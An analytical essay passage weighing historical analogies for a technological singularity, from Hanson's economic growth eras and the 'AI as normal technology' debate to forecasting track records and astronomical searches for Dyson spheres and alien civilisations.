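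If the next jump resembled the earlier ones, world economic output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson later widened this range to between a week and a month in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum. He thought the most likely cause would be machines that could do most mental work as well as people, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and no other single improvement would affect so much of the economy. The machines would not have to be smarter than humans, so even growth this fast could be a change of the first degree.

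The evidence for another jump is thin. Hanson generalises from only two jumps within the human economy, and in the abstract of a later version of his paper, he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new era within the next century. His preferred model also seems to have overestimated recent growth. It implies that world product would be growing by about 5.5% a year around 2020, but apart from the disruption of the pandemic, actual growth was between 3 and 4%.

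The main alternative to Hanson's series of eras is a single curve that accelerates continuously, like the growth equations that reach infinity. His best-fitting curve of this kind reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, against 1.7% for the series of eras. But the series has more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier. The 1960 population curve that Thorstad cites reached infinity on 13 November 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion.

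In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one commenter reported fitting a more careful version of the model to world product since 10,000 BC. In the notation used earlier for A, r was about 1.55, well above the threshold for explosive growth. But output rose faster during the Industrial Revolution than the fitted model predicted, so the commenter was open to the idea of separate eras. The commenter also thought the data were so bad that the mathematics might not improve much on an ordinary argument.

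Neither pattern can continue indefinitely. If each new era in Hanson's series lasted eight or nine doublings and grew 150 times faster than the one before, an era with a two-week doubling time would last about four months. The next would last less than a day, and infinitely many more would fit into the following day. The pattern has to break at some point, and it could break before the next jump as easily as after it.

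### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that electricity and the internet are better comparisons for AI. They accept that AI may transform society, since both of those technologies did, but they object to treating it as a separate species. They offer their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice about how to treat AI.

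Their prediction depends on the difference between inventing a method and changing how people live. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan uses language models as an example of an invention. A code editor built on one is a product, people then have to start using it, and finally they have to change how they work. Electric motors show how slow the last stage can be. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large motor gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations opened, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

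This is a strong argument about speed, but a much weaker one about whether the result would be new in kind, because a deep change can also spread slowly. Farming, for example, took thousands of years to cross Europe. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the essay moves from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies" and from there to "normal". AI's impacts could arrive gradually even if it is not a normal technology.

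Other critics dispute the comparison itself. The journalist Derek Thompson points out that cars changed the world but did not improve themselves. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that machines able to take over most human work would be conscious, and that living beside them would be like living beside Neanderthals again. That reply assumes such machines would be conscious, which no established theory can yet settle. Thompson's is better because it identifies a specific way AI might differ from electricity, which is by improving itself.

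Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they found it strange that many readers had come round to their view after the disappointing release of GPT-5. They asked how good those readers' earlier evidence had been if one product could change their minds. In June 2026 they still described the subject of their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

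The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are harder for them to explain than any product. A mathematician can use a new theorem without rebuilding a factory or waiting for a regulator. If AI advances faster than human institutions can adapt, we should expect to see this first in fields like mathematics, and to some extent we have. But we cannot infer that hospitals or power grids will change at the same speed.

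### Which comparison to use

The comparisons give wildly different forecasts, even when two of them use the same data.

| What AI is compared with | Earlier cases | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Major evolutionary transitions | Seven in about four billion years | Something new in kind, with a chance of about 1 in 6 million per century |
| Growth eras, counted in years | Two jumps in two million years | Much faster growth, with a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per century |
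| Growth eras, counted in doublings | A jump after every eight or nine doublings | Much faster growth, and it is already due |
| Electricity, the internet | Several in two centuries | Large effects over decades, and no new kind of mind |

The second and third rows differ only in whether they measure time in years or in doublings of the economy. Counting in years would have made the Industrial Revolution look almost impossible in 1700. Counting in doublings makes more sense if, as Hanson suggests, a larger economy has more chances to discover a new way of growing, but this reasoning already assumes a theory about what causes the jumps in growth.

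Any choice of historical comparison depends on assumptions about how AI will develop. Electricity is a good comparison if the main obstacle is getting people to adopt new tools, but a poor one if AI systems come to do the research that improves AI. Finding out which is true requires evidence about that feedback loop. History can still correct overconfidence on either side. It includes changes in kind, so nobody can dismiss the idea as unprecedented, but none of them happened in a month.

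### The long tradition of transcendence

At the 1998 symposium, the novelist David Brin placed the singularity in a long tradition of hopes for a higher state of existence. People had sought it through prayer, moral behaviour and mental discipline. Brin called the more recent attempts to reach it through knowledge and skill "techno-transcendentalism". His examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power too cheap to meter, space colonies, and the belief that encrypting everything would bring perfect freedom. He noticed that such hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society.

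Many of the technologies on his list were real. Reactors generate electricity, and encryption keeps messages private. The predictions failed because people expected these technologies to change everything else as well. If the singularity is a similar prediction, we should expect very capable machines but doubt that they will bring a new level of existence.

Brin nevertheless thought a singularity highly likely. He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading, so humanity needed a rapid increase in wisdom to survive, and that the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". This is a reason to want a singularity but not to expect one, which makes it a good example of the habit he had just described.

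Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more detailed comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt out of place in a corrupt world. They expected a new world to replace it soon and believed the faithful would live there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in popular books by roboticists and AI researchers such as Hans Moravec and Kurzweil. These researchers saw the body as weak and mortal, expected machines to bring about a better world, and hoped to live in it as uploads. In their books, evolution or the trend in computing guaranteed the outcome, as God did for the apocalyptic writers.

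The resemblance does not show that the predictions are false. Alchemists often had mystical reasons for hoping to turn one element into another, but physicists can now do it with a particle accelerator. Warnings about nuclear war also resemble the Book of Revelation, but nuclear missiles exist. Sceptics have comforting beliefs too, such as the belief that human beings will always be special.

But the comparison does give us a reason to put little weight on how confident believers are. If people have longed for the same ending for many centuries, we should expect many intelligent people to believe in a singularity whether or not one is coming. The resemblance is closest where the claims go furthest beyond the evidence, as in promises of immortality or a universe that wakes up. An argument about whether λ is greater than β has no obvious counterpart in scripture and has to be judged on its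 own merits.

### From "if" to "then"

In his 2007 paper *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann identified a more specific fault in debates about the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement. Arguments often began with a possibility, such as "if we could connect brains directly to computers", and went on to a consequence that seemed to need attention now. This led readers to treat a merely possible technology as one that was on its way. Nordmann thought this wasted scarce moral concern on imaginary problems when real ones needed it.

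It is easy to make this mistake about the singularity. Someone might argue that a superintelligence would master nanotechnology, that nanotechnology would let it scan brains, that brain scanning would let us become uploads, and that uploads could live for as long as the stars burn. Each step may sound fairly likely given the one before. But if the arrival of superintelligence and each of the four steps after it had a probability of 80%, the whole chain would have a probability of only 33%.

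Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that unlikely possibilities can still deserve attention if much depends on them. People insure their houses against fire, for example, without expecting one. Her reply answers Nordmann's point about priorities, at least for possibilities that present decisions can affect, but it doesn't make those possibilities more probable. Chalmers avoids the fault Nordmann criticized by stating his premises separately and listing what could defeat them. Yudkowsky came much closer to committing it when he claimed that none of our assumptions would survive.

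### Vinge's deadline

In 1993, Vinge forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, a prediction people can check. He gave dates because the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years predicting such things within thirty years.

Earlier forecasts support Platt's point. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Both his prediction and Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century failed. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that more than a third placed it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. The middle of Vinge's range was 24 or 25 years away, so his forecast was typical.

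Vinge's prediction has held up better than most. Nothing superhuman in his sense appeared before 2005, and in late 2026 the prediction still has four years to run. Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work that further improvements needed. There would be very powerful signal-processing machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". The speed of single processors did level off around then, because faster chips ran too hot, but engineers kept increasing total computing power by using many processors at once. AI systems now also do some of the design work.

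Whether greater-than-human intelligence has already arrived depends on the definition. No single person can answer questions on as many subjects as current systems can, and if that is enough, Vinge's date was right. But he meant a machine that surpassed humans generally, and he included being "awake" in his first route. Nobody has shown that any machine meets that description.

The narrow reading makes the rest of Vinge's account harder to defend. He expected superhuman intelligence to set off a runaway that would throw away "all the human rules, perhaps in the blink of an eye". Machines have surpassed people in parts of mathematics, and the human rules still hold. The best rough estimate is that the feedback loop in AI research is too weak to sustain itself. So either superhuman intelligence has arrived without immediately ending the human rules, or it has not arrived and the forecast remains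 open until the end of 2030.

Some people in the AI industry say the singularity has begun. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that it had started that year, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was "in the foothills". But Vinge meant a point where old models fail, so people who can describe the singularity to the IMF in ordinary economic language are probably talking about rapid progress instead.

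### Looking for waste heat

If other civilisations have had singularities, some of them may have rebuilt their surroundings on a scale that astronomers could see. In 1960 Freeman Dyson suggested looking for their waste heat. A growing civilisation might eventually surround its star with machines that captured most of the light, an arrangement now called a Dyson sphere. Whatever the machines used the energy for, they would have to release it as heat or they would melt. Machines near room temperature would radiate mostly in the infrared, at wavelengths of about a hundredth of a millimetre, so the star would look dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

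This method does not require us to understand the builders, because even a mind that no human could understand has to give off the energy it uses.

In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University reported a search of about 100,000 galaxies for civilisations that had spread through a whole galaxy. They used data from WISE, an infrared space telescope, because machines powered by starlight would give off waste heat as infrared. They found no galaxy in which machines could be turning more than 85% of the starlight into waste heat. Fifty galaxies emitted enough infrared for the share to be more than half, but dust also turns starlight into infrared where many stars are forming, and some of these galaxies were already well-known examples of this.

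Michael Garrett then checked 93 of the most promising sources. In ordinary star-forming galaxies, radio and infrared brightness rise together, because young, massive stars produce both. Waste heat from machines would add infrared without the matching radio waves. Most of the sources followed the ordinary pattern, and Garrett concluded that civilisations using the energy of an entire galaxy are very rare or absent in the nearby universe.

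Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for Dyson spheres around stars in our own galaxy. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues compared measurements of about five million stars with models of spheres that block between a tenth and nine-tenths of a star's light. After they removed nebulae, young stars and faulty images, seven candidates remained, all small red stars with more infrared light than expected.

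Later that year, Tongtian Ren, Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources close to three of the seven stars. They argued that distant galaxies full of hot dust lay almost directly behind the stars, so WISE had combined the galaxies' infrared with the starlight. Such galaxies are common enough that a sample of five million stars could easily include seven of these alignments. In 2025, sharper radio images confirmed that the source near one candidate was a distant galaxy with an active black hole at its centre. Nobody has ruled out the other four candidates in the same way, but a chance alignment is a much more ordinary explanation than a Dyson sphere.

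These searches do not rule out extensive engineering. Griffith's would have missed a civilisation that used a tenth of the stars in its galaxy. Both would have trouble detecting very cold machines. Machines at 30 K would radiate heat at wavelengths of about a tenth of a millimetre, beyond the range of WISE, although they would need ten thousand times as much surface as machines at 300 K to radiate the same power.

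Distance can also hide an expanding civilisation. Suppose that one 100 million light years away spreads towards us at 99% of the speed of light. Light from the start of its expansion would reach us after 100 million years, and its first ships would arrive only about a million years later. Anyone in the path of such an expansion would therefore see nothing unusual for most of history.

### Why nobody seems to have rebuilt the galaxy

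Our own galaxy is the hardest case to explain. Ships travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in ten million years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so a single expanding civilisation would have had ample time to reach every star.

One explanation is that there has never been another civilisation in our galaxy. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that this is much less surprising than it sounds. Scientists usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, such as the fraction of planets on which life begins. If there are nine factors, each about one in ten, and a hundred billion stars, we would expect about a hundred civilisations, and it would be almost impossible for the galaxy to be empty. But if we know only that each factor lies somewhere between zero and one in five, the average is still a hundred, yet there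 is about a 21% chance that the galaxy is empty. The average stays high because a few combinations of values produce a great many civilisations.

The real uncertainty is much wider than this, because nobody knows the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, even to within many powers of ten. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord took this into account, along with the fact that we have seen no sign of other civilizations. They estimated a probability of between 53% and 99.6% that we are alone in the galaxy, and between 39% and 85% that we are alone in the observable universe. These ranges mostly reflect how little anyone knows about the origin of life, and finding life on Mars that began independently would change them a great deal.

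If the origin of complex cells, one of the major transitions, was a fluke, most living planets may contain only bacteria. But the transitions may have been easier than they look. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* suggests that they may have been unable to happen until conditions were right, such as enough oxygen in the air, and that intelligence might then arise fairly often on planets like ours.

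A second explanation is that advanced minds turn inward. John Smart argued in 2012 that civilisations always move towards smaller, denser and more efficient technology, and eventually live in computers close to the density of a black hole, cut off from the rest of the universe and with no use for distant stars. Vinge had similarly suggested that other civilisations might be so weird that we could not interact with them. If either was right, changes of the second and third degree might be common but invisible to us, with new kinds of mind living in designed worlds that take up hardly any space.

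Smart's explanation requires every group in every civilisation to choose to stay at home. As Schwitzgebel's argument about evolution implies, one lineage that preferred to spread would soon outnumber those that stayed. Minds that valued computing would also have a reason to collect more matter, since a galaxy can support more computation than a single star. And we would see the same empty sky if there were nobody there, so it can't count as evidence for Smart's explanation in particular.

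In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed a variation in which civilisations are asleep, waiting for the universe to cool so that erasing each bit will take less energy. Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied that there is little to gain by waiting, because a civilisation can already release its waste heat into the cold of deep space. A sleeping civilisation would also have to stop others from using up its stars.

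The third explanation is that technology changes less than enthusiasts expect. Progress may level off well before anyone can rebuild a galaxy, or, as Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum suggested in 2009, the civilisations that last may be those that learn to stop growing. Either possibility would count against the larger claims about the singularity, but also against ordinary expectations of growth. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If that rose by 2% a year, it would match the Sun's output in about 1,500 years, even without superintelligence. So the silence is evidence against the existence of any civilisation that keeps growing, whether or not it passes through a singularity.

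The first explanation, that no other civilisations exist, is the most convincing because it requires no assumption about what aliens want. It is also the least informative about what would happen here, because an empty-looking sky is evidence against large-scale rebuilding only to the extent that other civilisations exist to attempt it.

Astronomers have found no convincing sign of altered physics either. Searches for varying physical constants in light from distant galaxies also test whether any civilisation there had changed the effective laws of physics by the time the light left. These searches could not detect a bubble of new vacuum, because nobody could observe one before it arrived.
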